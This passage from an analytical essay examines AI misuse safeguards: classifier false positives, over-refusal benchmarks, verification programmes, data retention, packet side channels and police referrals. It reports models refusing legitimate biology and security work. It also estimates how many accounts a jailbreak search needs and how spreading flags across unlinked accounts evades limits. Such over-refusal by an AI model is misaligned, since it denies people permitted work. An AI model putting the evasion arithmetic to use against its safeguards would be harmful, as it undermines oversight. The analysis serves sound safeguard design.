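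This works only if the errors are independent, meaning that one false flag doesn't make another more likely. They aren't independent for a biologist or a security researcher, whose daily work resembles misuse. If 500 of the accounts belong to such specialists, and the classifier flags 5% of their exchanges but only 0.025% of everyone else's, the average is still 0.05%.

| | Errors spread evenly | Half the errors fall on 500 specialists |
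|---|---|---|
| Average false positive rate | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Innocent accounts with three or more flags | 2 | About 440, nearly all specialists |
| Harmful accounts with three or more flags | 10 | 10 |
| Share of selected accounts that are harmful | 83% | 2% |

Each specialist has an 88% chance of reaching three flags. The three-flag rule protects people who trigger the classifier by chance, but an operator that closed accounts under it would lose most of its biologists and security researchers.

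### Why the same people get flagged again

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused or deflected 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for requests to make systems harder to attack, 34.3% for requests to analyse malware and zero for requests to read logs.

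Campbell and colleagues also compared each request with the ten most similar ones. The refusal rate was 32.7% among the neighbours of refused requests and 12.3% among the neighbours of other requests. These refusals came mostly from the models' own training rather than from separate classifiers, and the models are old. But refusals cluster because defenders have to discuss attacks in the same words as attackers, which is still true.

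Explaining the purpose of a request made refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the claim from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. A likely reason is that attackers often make false claims of this kind, as the GTG-1002 group did.

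Sometimes a safeguard repeats an error because it is checking the same text again. Mike Loukides, who writes for O'Reilly Radar, had used a saved set of instructions with Claude every day for a couple of months when Sonnet 5's cyber safeguards started blocking it. It still worked with the smaller Haiku model. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that earlier material in a conversation could cause Claude to reject even a simple follow-up message, so security researchers had to start over.

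False flags disrupt agent tasks more than chats, because one block can end a long task. If each step has a 5% chance of a false flag and errors are independent, a 20-step task has a 64% chance of at least one false flag.

### Complaints and tests in 2026

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, security researchers complained that it refused anything loosely connected with their field. One said it wouldn't even read a blog post (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*). Anthropic had warned that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests but said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*).

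An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, suggests that the rate varied widely around that average. It put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects, and the safeguards blocked 43. They blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but all 15 on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions is a small sample, but a classifier that blocked 80% of such questions would have only about a 4% chance of blocking all 15. Anthropic's August update has made these figures out of date.

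Larger tests of harmless biology give very different results for the same models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) asked for help with protein design and related tasks involving ordinary human proteins. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) asked 144 questions that models should always answer, some of them close to dangerous topics.

| Model | Refused in *RefusalBench* | Refused in *BioTIER* |
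|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | About 2% or less |
| Most other models | 6% or less | About 2% or less |

The difference probably arises because Marshall and colleagues' harmless questions tend to be short and conceptual, while Weidener and colleagues asked for practical work. Even within *RefusalBench*, Anthropic's models refused 10% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure but 84% of those to design an enzyme. A student and a protein engineer could therefore give very different but accurate accounts of how often the same model refuses.

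Refusing more harmless requests doesn't always make a model safer. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, refusals of the harmless requests in *RefusalBench* rose from 33% to 77%, but both versions already refused every request in the riskiest group. Users also noticed a surge in blocks, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. By contrast, when Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro after some weeks, its refusals of risky questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the rate at which it answered harmless ones had changed by no more than about two percentage points.

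*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 tasks with a concealed hazard. One legitimate task was to design molecules that bind a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. One hazardous task asked for help producing an unnamed protein, which an agent could identify as a toxin only by examining the attached file. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones.

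That result is weaker evidence against the filters than it seems, because the test's designers kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks, while the legitimate ones were full of them. It does show that the filters reacted mostly to vocabulary. A scientist who writes plainly about toxins will trigger such a filter more often than someone who hides a reference to one in a file.

### Who bears the errors of each safeguard

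| Safeguard | Whom it wrongly stops | What they lose | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Biologists, security researchers and students of those subjects | An answer, often every time they ask | Apply for verified access or use another model |
| Rate limit | Heavy users and people who share a network address | Time | Wait, or ask for a higher limit |
| Session cap | People with long legitimate tasks, such as writing a book | The rest of the day's work | Wait until the cap resets |
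| Compute threshold | Developers of large but harmless models | Money and staff time for tests and reports | Contest the classification, where the law allows it |

Rate limits can be unfair to people on shared networks. If 3,000 students at a university each send ten requests a day from one network address, the provider sees 30,000 requests a day, as many as Moonshot's relay sent through 5,380 accounts. A limit on that address strict enough to stop Moonshot would also stop the university. Heavy users are easier to help because they can plan for a published limit and pay for a higher one, whereas a biologist can't know in advance which sentence will trigger a classifier.

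A session cap is cruder than a classifier, but a larger share of the users it stops might be the ones it is meant for. Suppose that 1% of a million users are dependent on a chatbot, and that a cap stops 60% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would stop 6,000 dependent users and 49,500 others, so about 11% of those stopped would be dependent. That is higher than the classifier's 1.9%, even though the cap's false positive rate is 100 times higher, because the harm it targets is 1,000 times more common.

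Compute thresholds directly affect far fewer people. A false positive occurs when a company has to test and document a model that turns out to pose little risk. A small developer may find that testing and documentation hard to afford.

### Milder responses, human review and appeals

The easiest remedy is to reduce the harm from each mistaken block, as Fable 5 does by falling back to a weaker model. Anthropic says the alternative to launching with very broad biology blocks was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. A fallback suits a patient who wants to understand a lab result, but is less useful to a scientist who needs the stronger model. It is safe only if the weaker model can't provide the dangerous help. Some products don't offer a fallback. In the exam-question test, which used Claude Code, a block produced an error message and no answer.

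Human review can correct errors before they lead to a ban, but at five minutes per flag, reviewing the 5,095 flags in the example would take about 425 hours a day, or 53 full-time reviewers. Only one flag in 54 would be correct, and reviewers who see that many false alarms may start approving everything. Reviewing only accounts with three or more flags would cut the number of cases to about 450, but most would involve specialists, whose work takes expertise to judge.

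Appeals rely on users to start the process, which keeps costs down. They make most sense for suspended accounts, because a user with a single blocked answer will normally have rephrased the question or gone elsewhere before anyone replies. An appeal process also has to limit what it reveals, since an attacker can appeal too and learn from the explanation what the safeguard allows and what it blocks.

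### Trusted access

A trusted-access programme relaxes the safeguards for people whose work the provider has checked. This avoids the problem with claims made in a prompt, because the evidence comes from outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
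| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days, and even approved users may still run into some blocks on work their tier allows.

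The programme leaves out some legitimate users. People on the free plan can't apply, and independent researchers can't get the tier that covers writing exploits. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old and two testers with security certificates. In October, Anthropic also said on its *Cyber Verification Program* page that it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Applicants must pass an identity check and meet security requirements that get stricter with each tier.

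Suppose 300 of the 500 specialists join such a programme and their false positive rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. The three-flag rule would then select about 180 specialists instead of 440. About four of the 180 would be members, and the rest would be people who didn't apply or didn't qualify, such as students and freelancers.

Credentials are also imperfect evidence of good intentions. According to Anthropic, one attacker in the ShinyHunters cases broke into and extorted two companies, and claimed to have also collected legitimate rewards from them for reporting security flaws. Verification makes misuse riskier for the named account holder, but the provider still has to watch what approved users do.

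Biologists have waited longer for access. In August, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus-class models while it enrolled the first participants in a programme for stronger ones. It now has a Life Sciences Verification Program with more permissive safeguards. Marshall and colleagues suggest sorting topics as well as users. Models would refuse to help nearly everyone with a narrow set of catastrophic topics, help only verified scientists with dual-use research, and answer all other biology questions freely. Most students and doctors would then not need verification, provided classifiers can tell these categories apart.

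### Signs that someone is undercounting

A company can publish an accurate error rate that hides most of the problem. This happens most often when the rate is averaged over all traffic, since an overall rate of 0.05% can include a rate of 5% for specialists. Counting exchanges instead of accounts can also hide the problem. In the flag-counting example, errors on 0.05% of exchanges affect 4.9% of accounts, and a company may prefer to publish the smaller number.

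The estimate also depends on what counts as a block. In *RefusalBench*, models refused 20% of harmless requests outright, or 38% if partial answers are included. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, GPT-5.5 itself declined only 4% of the legitimate tasks, but OpenAI's filter blocked another 40% before the model could respond. A study that counted only the model's own refusals would miss ten of every eleven blocked tasks.

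Complaints are a poor measure of how many legitimate users are stopped. If 2% of the people behind the 5,000 daily false flags appealed and the company upheld half the appeals, it would record 50 errors, a hundredth of the true number. People can't complain about blocks they can't see, such as those from Fable 5's hidden safeguards on AI development. When Anthropic agreed to make those safeguards visible, it also promised to return a reason for each request flagged through its programming interface, according to the statement Willison quotes. Returning reasons makes it easier for customers to keep their own count.

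The false positive rate can fall because legitimate users give up and leave. If half of the 500 specialists left, the average rate would drop by a quarter, from 0.05% to just under 0.04%, without any change to the classifier. A company should therefore report whether specialists are still using the service, and how often people reword a blocked request and try again.

The most direct check is to have independent experts label a random sample of flags. In the opening example, they would find about nine correct flags in a sample of 500, so even a modest sample would be enough to disprove a claim that most flags were correct. Some cases will be hard to label. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that all five biology cases in Anthropic's September report involved scientists. A reviewer therefore can't mark a flag as false just because the user has a laboratory. Reporting the doubtful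 cases separately would keep the company from counting them all in its own favour.

A random sample of flags misses people who stopped asking, so the company also needs a fixed set of harmless requests written by working specialists. It should rerun the set after every update, because safeguards can change without a new model release. When Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models after some weeks, refusal rates on risky questions had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points for three of them.

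## Deciding what user data to read and keep

An expert has to read a flagged conversation to judge whether the flag was right, so the provider has to store it. A provider that wants accurate safeguards therefore has a reason to store more text than its users would like. Listing what each safeguard typically needs helps the provider decide how much to keep.

| Safeguard | What it collects | Who can see it | How long the provider needs it | What a flag leads to |
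|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit on one account | Counts of requests, tokens or spending | Software, billing staff | Minutes, or a month for a spending cap | Rejected requests |
| Rate limit across linked accounts | Payment details, network addresses, sometimes identity documents | Fraud investigators, verification companies | As long as a banned customer might return | A ban on the whole group |
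| Time limit for minors | Message times and an age estimate, sometimes a selfie or identity document | Software, age-check companies | A day for the timer, longer for the age result | A reminder or a lockout |
| Classifier on one exchange | The prompt and the answer | Software | Seconds | A blocked answer |
| Monitoring across conversations | Prompts, answers and links between accounts | Software, then reviewers | Weeks or months | An investigation, a ban or, rarely, a call to the police |
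| Compute threshold | The developer's training records | The developer and the regulator | Years | Tests and reports |

Some of the content-blind safeguards collect more than a classifier that checks one exchange and then discards it.

### Content-blind safeguards can be intrusive

A cap on one account's requests is about as private as a safeguard can be, because the service only needs to keep a count. But a provider that wants to make it harder for users to evade the cap by opening several accounts ends up storing card numbers, network addresses and perhaps passports, which may be more useful to a thief than most chats.

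A provider can store a hash of each card number instead of the number itself, but an ordinary hash gives little protection. A 16-digit card number begins with at least six digits that identify the issuer and ends with a check digit that depends on the rest. That leaves at most a billion possibilities per issuer code, and a thief who steals the hashes can use a computer to hash them all in minutes and look for matches. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret key, prevents this as long as the thief doesn't also get the key.

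Time limits for minors have a similar drawback, since the service has to find out who is a minor. Suppose it has a million users, 100,000 of them under 18, and its software can't confidently classify 15% of the adults. If the service treats doubtful cases as minors, as OpenAI does, 135,000 adults have to prove their age or accept a teenager's limits, which is more than the number of minors on the service.

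Metadata can also be kept longer than the conversation. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the activity feed that business customers can use for compliance goes back six years, while chats follow each organisation's own retention policy. Governments often request this kind of data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 government requests for data other than content in the first half of 2026, and 146 for content. According to JCCF (2026), a civil liberties group that opposes Canada's Bill C-22, the bill, introduced in March 2026, would make it easier for police to get subscriber information and would let the government require service providers to retain metadata.

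### What encrypted traffic reveals

A chatbot usually sends its answer a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words, but an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can still see each packet's size and arrival time.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether the sizes and timing of encrypted packets reveal the topic of a question. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent them repeatedly to 28 models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the packet data.

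In projected traffic with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering, an observer could identify 5 to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the 28 models. Other models leaked much less, and for Amazon's two Nova models, nearly every flag would have been wrong.

The 100% projected precision is uncertain because, at the setting that catches 20% of target conversations, a single false alarm among about 2,300 harmless test questions would have cut it to between 4 and 5%. At the setting that catches half the target conversations, four models have a projected precision of 10.5%, which is what one false alarm would produce. The test also used only one topic and single questions. However, the attack on one model improved steadily with more training data, and a long conversation may reveal more than one question does.

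OpenAI and Microsoft have since started adding text of random length to each piece of an answer. Providers can also send several tokens together or insert fake packets. On GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect, each of these defences lowered the attack's score on a standard accuracy measure from about 98% to 93–95%. McDonald and Bar Or think that padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques, but expect attackers to improve. *NetEcho* (2025) describes how an observer can estimate the lengths of the words in each packet and use them to infer what the answer said, not just its topic.

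If a provider deletes a user's text but keeps the exact size and time of every packet, it still has a clue to what the user asked. A rate limit works just as well if the provider keeps totals per minute instead.

### Scoring, reading and storing

A provider can score a message without storing it, and store it without anyone reading it. Scoring, storing and reading are different intrusions, and a privacy policy should cover each separately.

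Automated scoring intrudes least on privacy if the provider discards the text immediately. Human review feels more invasive and makes the user's privacy depend on individual employees. Storing the text creates a risk even if nobody reads it, because hackers can steal it and courts can demand it.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained reviewers assess flagged ChatGPT conversations. Their access is limited, but they look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns of behaviour over time, because reading only the flagged message would lead to more mistakes.

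Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes stricter rules for business customers whose chats the company previously didn't store. By default, no employee can read the chats. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the chats after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

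Because of the exception for flagged text, a user who is wrongly flagged loses privacy as well as an answer. An archived version of Anthropic's privacy policy also lets the company use flagged chats to improve its detection of misuse. False flags are concentrated among biologists and security researchers, so reviewers will read far more of their work than anyone else's, and the company will keep it longer. Deleting a chat promptly after a reviewer clears it would reduce this unfairness.

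Storing a short note instead of the whole chat keeps less text but doesn't necessarily reduce the privacy risk. For example, one of OpenAI's safety summaries might record that a user mentioned suicide, which is more sensitive than almost anything else in the conversation.

### What zero data retention hides

Under zero data retention, a provider keeps no prompts or outputs once it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that safety software still checks each exchange as it happens. Even under this policy, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report, and Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

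The provider can still block a request for a nerve agent, but it can't compare today's prompts with last week's. Anthropic cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described a subtler case, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can spot it, and each question looks like ordinary research.

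Saved classifier scores would help with the first case, because hundreds of borderline scores from one account are suspicious even without the text. They wouldn't help with Houze's example, where every score is low.

For this reason, Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its most capable models since June 9, 2026, starting with Fable 5. It applied the rule even to business customers who previously had zero retention. According to The Next Web, the company wrote in a risk report that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

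A 30-day retention period fits the timing of some known attacks reasonably well. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign within two weeks, and the attacker with the stolen API key used it for about three weeks. Alibaba's copying lasted longer, but a month of its traffic would have contained plenty of evidence. Neither the retention policy nor Anthropic's later announcement about it includes how many attacks the company found only because it had stored the text, so it is hard to say whether 30 days is much better than seven.

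Keeping user data for longer puts more of it at risk. A service with 10 million exchanges a day holds 300 million of them under a 30-day rule and 70 million under a seven-day rule, and one break-in could expose them all. Banks, hospitals and law firms may also have promised clients that nobody else would hold their data. According to The Next Web, storage by the provider is also awkward to approve under the EU's data protection law.

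Deletion also protects users from governments. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025) allows disclosure only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. A company that has deleted its users' chats can't disclose them even in those cases.

Anthropic is right that some misuse shows up only across multiple requests, but that doesn't mean the provider has to hold the data. By September, Anthropic had accepted this for many of its business customers.

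### Leaving the data with the customer

Anthropic and OpenAI have announced systems that look for patterns across conversations without showing the text to their staff. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes one that the company designed with more than 100 businesses and planned to introduce in phases starting this autumn. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August and planned to start rolling it out in September.

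| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chats stay | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | With the customer, or at OpenAI under keys that only the customer holds |
| What examines them | Automated systems, over a rolling window | Automated systems, across related exchanges |
| Who gets the details of a flag | The customer | The customer |
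| What the provider's staff need to see | No chats | The type and severity of the activity, but no chats |

Both designs suit a bank worried about a stolen key or a rogue employee, because the bank wants to know and can investigate. They are weaker if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic's alert would then go to the person it concerns, and the announcement doesn't explain what happens if that person ignores it. OpenAI can act on the signal it receives, but it can't read the evidence. To appeal, an innocent customer may then have to hand over the text that the system was built to protect.

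Neither arrangement does much for ordinary users. Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic already stores chats on its consumer plans. Companies therefore get the strongest privacy protection, and consumers get the standard terms even when they discuss their health or marriage with a chatbot.

### Sealed hardware, devices and aggregates

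A customer still has to trust that the automated system does only what the provider claims. Sealed hardware, usually called confidential computing, can provide some evidence. It works roughly as follows:

1. The processor encrypts the memory a program uses, so the people running the machine can't read it.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the program it has loaded. This is called remote attestation.
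3. The user's device compares the fingerprint with that of a program outside experts have inspected, and sends the chat only if they match.
4. The program scores the chat and releases nothing except a limited signal.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about work at OpenAI, Tetali argues that such techniques give stronger guarantees than a written policy. He also lists unsolved problems, including software updates, appeals, incidents and deciding whom users must trust. Updates are especially difficult for safeguards because a provider may need to retrain a classifier within days of a new jailbreak, and each new version has a new fingerprint that someone has to inspect. Attestation also proves only which program is running, so a program that flags political dissent can pass it too. And an observer on the network can still study the packets that carry the answer out of the sealed machine.

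Another option is to run the classifier on the user's phone or computer and report only its result. Small models can already do useful work on text. For example, OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which masks names, addresses, account numbers and passwords, uses only 50 million of its 1.5 billion parameters at a time. Masking a name hides who a chat is about but leaves its subject readable, and a hosted model still has to receive the rest of the prompt.

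A safeguard on the user's own device is weak against attackers because the user controls the device. An attacker can disable the classifier or privately test thousands of prompts against a copy of it. The safeguard works better for people who want its protection, such as a family that wants warnings about self-harm without sending a child's chats to reviewers.

Another objection, from the older debate about scanning encrypted messages, is that governments could repurpose a scanning system. In 2021, Apple planned to check photos on users' devices against a list of known child abuse images before upload. Critics said a government could order the company to add other pictures to the list, and Apple later dropped the plan. A chatbot classifier would be easier to repurpose, because its developers can train it to recognise a new topic, whereas Apple's system could only match particular pictures.

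Aggregate analysis avoids judging individuals. Software labels each chat by topic, counts the chats and shows analysts only the totals. The analysts may also drop small groups or add random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is included. OpenAI's researchers used automated labels this way to estimate how common emotional conversations with ChatGPT are.

Totals are good for finding base rates and spotting new kinds of misuse, but they hide lone attackers by design. If the software reports only topics that at least 1,000 people discussed, ten people planning an attack will not appear. Lowering the minimum to ten would reveal them, but it would also reveal harmless groups of the same size.

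### When to tell the police

All of these techniques reduce how often the provider's staff read chats, but when a user may be about to kill someone, a person still has to read the chat and decide what to do.

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers had considered whether to tell the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral. The attacker then opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

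O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would now refer the June 2025 account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

What happened inside OpenAI is disputed. Lawsuits by victims and people present at the shooting allege that the company's investigators recommended telling the police and that its global affairs team overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies that the head of that team took part in the decision or that public relations played any role. British Columbia has filed its own suit (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI refused to give the province the chats, which have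 never become public, so outsiders can't judge whether its reviewers misread them or applied a bad rule.

The case is a poor argument for reading or storing more conversations, because OpenAI's software found the first account and its staff read the chats eight months before the attack. The failures came later, when OpenAI decided not to call the police and missed the second account. Better account linking might have caught the second account, but it would reduce privacy by requiring the company to keep data that identifies people it has banned.

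A lower threshold for referrals has drawbacks too. Suppose that 20 of a service's 100 million users are preparing a serious attack, and that after human review the provider refers 15 of them and one in 100,000 of its other users. The police would receive about 1,015 names, and only 1.5% of them would belong to people preparing an attack. OpenAI defended its high threshold partly by saying that a police visit can be distressing, according to Seek Your Sounds, a Canadian radio site. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, called reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026).

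Even so, requiring imminent planning seems too strict. Police can check whether someone has weapons or a history of threats before visiting them, which a chatbot company can't. A specific threat by a user who seems serious should be enough for a referral, even without a date. Suicidal users are different because armed police may make the danger worse. In 2025, OpenAI said it didn't automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

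Child abuse images are much easier to report than planned shootings, because the law is clear and most reports come from hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known images. There is no equivalent set of fingerprints for detecting planned shootings. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists 14,825 child abuse reports for the first half of 2026, about 85% of them from hash matching.

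Canada's government responded with a bill that would make companies report their criteria for notifying the police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). The bill covers chatbots but not private messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, Cheng reports. Geist (2026) had already pointed out that a chatbot prompt has no audience either, since normally only the user and the provider can see it. Treating them differently makes some sense, because a chatbot provider can read the messages and its product writes half of them. But users may feel that both kinds of conversation are equally private.

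Publishing the criteria for referring users to the police would let outsiders debate the threshold before the next attack. Companies should also record who made each decision and why, and publish how many people they refer and how many of those referrals the police found useful. OpenAI's transparency page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation over six months, but has no figure for the threats of violence the company chose to report to the police.

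## Combining the safeguards and testing them

AI companies rarely rely on one safeguard. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. It tried to make jailbreaks narrow or very hard to find, and counted on monitoring to shut down any that worked. A plan like this needs content-blind and content-aware safeguards to work together, which they can do in three ways.

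| Combination | Example | Who gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity triggers a reading of content | The EU's compute threshold, above which a developer must evaluate its model | Anyone who stays under the quantity |
| A content flag tightens a quantity limit | OpenAI's temporary suspension of access to its cyber models | Anyone with another account ready |
| The service counts flags across an account or network | OpenAI's warnings and bans for organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests | Anyone who spreads the flags over accounts that nobody has linked |

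### Reading what a count selects

Under the AI Act, training compute determines which models a developer has to evaluate, and the evaluation then tests what those models can do. Similarly, on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, authorised Microsoft staff may read customers' prompts and answers that belong to a potentially abusive pattern of use, even if no classifier flagged them individually.

Having a classifier read only the conversations that a message count selects protects privacy and saves money, but the classifier can't find cases that the count missed. If the count selects 60% of the conversations in which someone is in crisis, and the classifier recognises 90% of those, together they find 54%.

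When people review the flags, the number of reviewers limits how many flags are useful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets a monitor's threshold using only its scores on harmless traffic, so that false alarms stay within a fixed limit. Twenty reviewers who spend five minutes on each flag can read 1,920 a day. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, they can handle a false positive rate of about 0.019%. Some monitors can't reach that rate at any threshold, and an operator using one of these needs a better monitor or more reviewers.

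### Letting flags change the limits

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company throttle or limit access for users it suspects of a violation. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a harsher measure, in which OpenAI can suspend access to the model if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. A customer who can't wait for the seven-day suspension to end has to contact support.

Lowering an account's request limit is a suitable response to a flag that is probably wrong. If a flag cuts the limit from 1,000 requests a day to 50 for a week, someone testing variations of a jailbreak can send only 350 requests instead of 7,000, while a pharmacist flagged by mistake can still ask 50 questions a day. A flag can also make the content checks stricter. OpenAI's Astra model, for example, refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

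Counting flags lets the response get more severe as evidence builds up. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

The count is fair only if the same person is responsible for all the flags. An app with a million users may have a single account with OpenAI, so OpenAI recommends that developers attach a code identifying the user to each request. OpenAI can then block that user instead of the whole app. But it can't currently unblock a code, so a mistaken block is hard to undo, and a blocked user can come back if the app lets them open a new account.

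Resellers cause the same problem without the codes. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Counting flags by account would have combined all of these customers' flags as if they came from one person.

### How many accounts an attack takes

Closing accounts after a certain number of flags limits how long an attacker can practise on each one. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme made about 198,000 attempts against its production classifiers and found one serious vulnerability. If a service closes each account after 50 attempts, then

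accounts needed = attempts needed / attempts per account = 198,000 / 50 = 3,960

or about 4,000. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, enough for a million attempts. The closures wouldn't stand out by their number either. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day, so the whole attack would add only half a day's worth of bans.

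The calculation assumes that the service notices every attempt, that all attempts are equally productive, and that the attacker hasn't practised on other models. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what happens if these assumptions fail. The last row shows how much the service gains by linking accounts.

| What changes | Attempts needed on this model | Attempts per account | Accounts needed |
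|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 198,000 | 50 | 3,960 |
| The service notices only one attempt in five | 198,000 | 250 | 792 |
| The attacker's attempts are ten times as productive | 19,800 | 50 | 396 |
| The attacker does 90% of the search on another model | 19,800 | 50 | 396 |
| All three of these | 1,980 | 250 | 8 |
| The service links accounts in groups of 20 and closes a group after 50 attempts | 198,000 | 2.5 | 79,200 |

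Attempts aren't all equally productive. The person who found the vulnerability took 30 hours. Participants averaged about 114 attempts an hour, which suggests this person made roughly 3,400 attempts and would have needed only 69 accounts. An attacker can't count on being that good or lucky, but a government could hire several people who are.

The 198,000 figure is also unreliable because it depends on a single discovery. If attempts succeed at random, one success in 198,000 is compatible with a true rate between one in 36,000 and one in 7.8 million (a 95% confidence interval). The attacker might therefore need as few as 710 accounts or as many as 156,000. Cunningham and colleagues also counted only attempts by participants whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were using the programme for something else.

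Success also makes later attempts more productive. In September, Anthropic described an unnamed AI lab that wanted Claude's hidden reasoning. The lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. The vast majority failed, but the lab then used the techniques that worked in a larger attack. If each account had been closed after 50 attempts, the test would have taken at least 240 accounts. The larger attack could have needed far fewer accounts for its size, because the lab no longer had to send thousands of requests that were likely to fail.

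An account limit therefore slows the search but does much less once the search succeeds. The best time to act is before then, while a group of accounts is sending thousands of different requests and getting mostly refusals.

The price of an account can matter more than the number of attempts it allows. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines a novice attacker as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. If an account costs $30 because of an identity check, $30,000 buys 1,000 accounts, which allow 50,000 attempts in total. At the bounty's average rate, that gives a 22% chance of finding a serious vulnerability. If accounts cost $1, the same money buys 1.5 million attempts, and the attacker will almost certainly find one.

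The operator also has to choose the period over which to count the 50 flags. A security researcher who sends 100 requests a day, 5% of which the classifier wrongly flags, reaches 50 flags in ten days. If the limit is 50 flags a day, the researcher will almost never reach it. But an attacker can then send 49 flagged requests a day from each account indefinitely, and needs only 135 accounts to make 198,000 attempts in a month. Setting both a daily and a monthly limit would reduce this problem, though the monthly limit would have to be higher for verified specialists.

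### When two layers fail together

The miss rates of two safeguards can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently, meaning that an attack that gets past the first is no more likely than any other to get past the second. In that case, two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1%.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 attacks are plain and 100 are disguised, and that both safeguards have trouble with the disguise.

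| Attacks | Number | Missed by each safeguard | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 900 | 18 (2%) | 0.4 (0.04%) |
| Disguised | 100 | 82 (82%) | 67 (67%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 68 (6.8%) |

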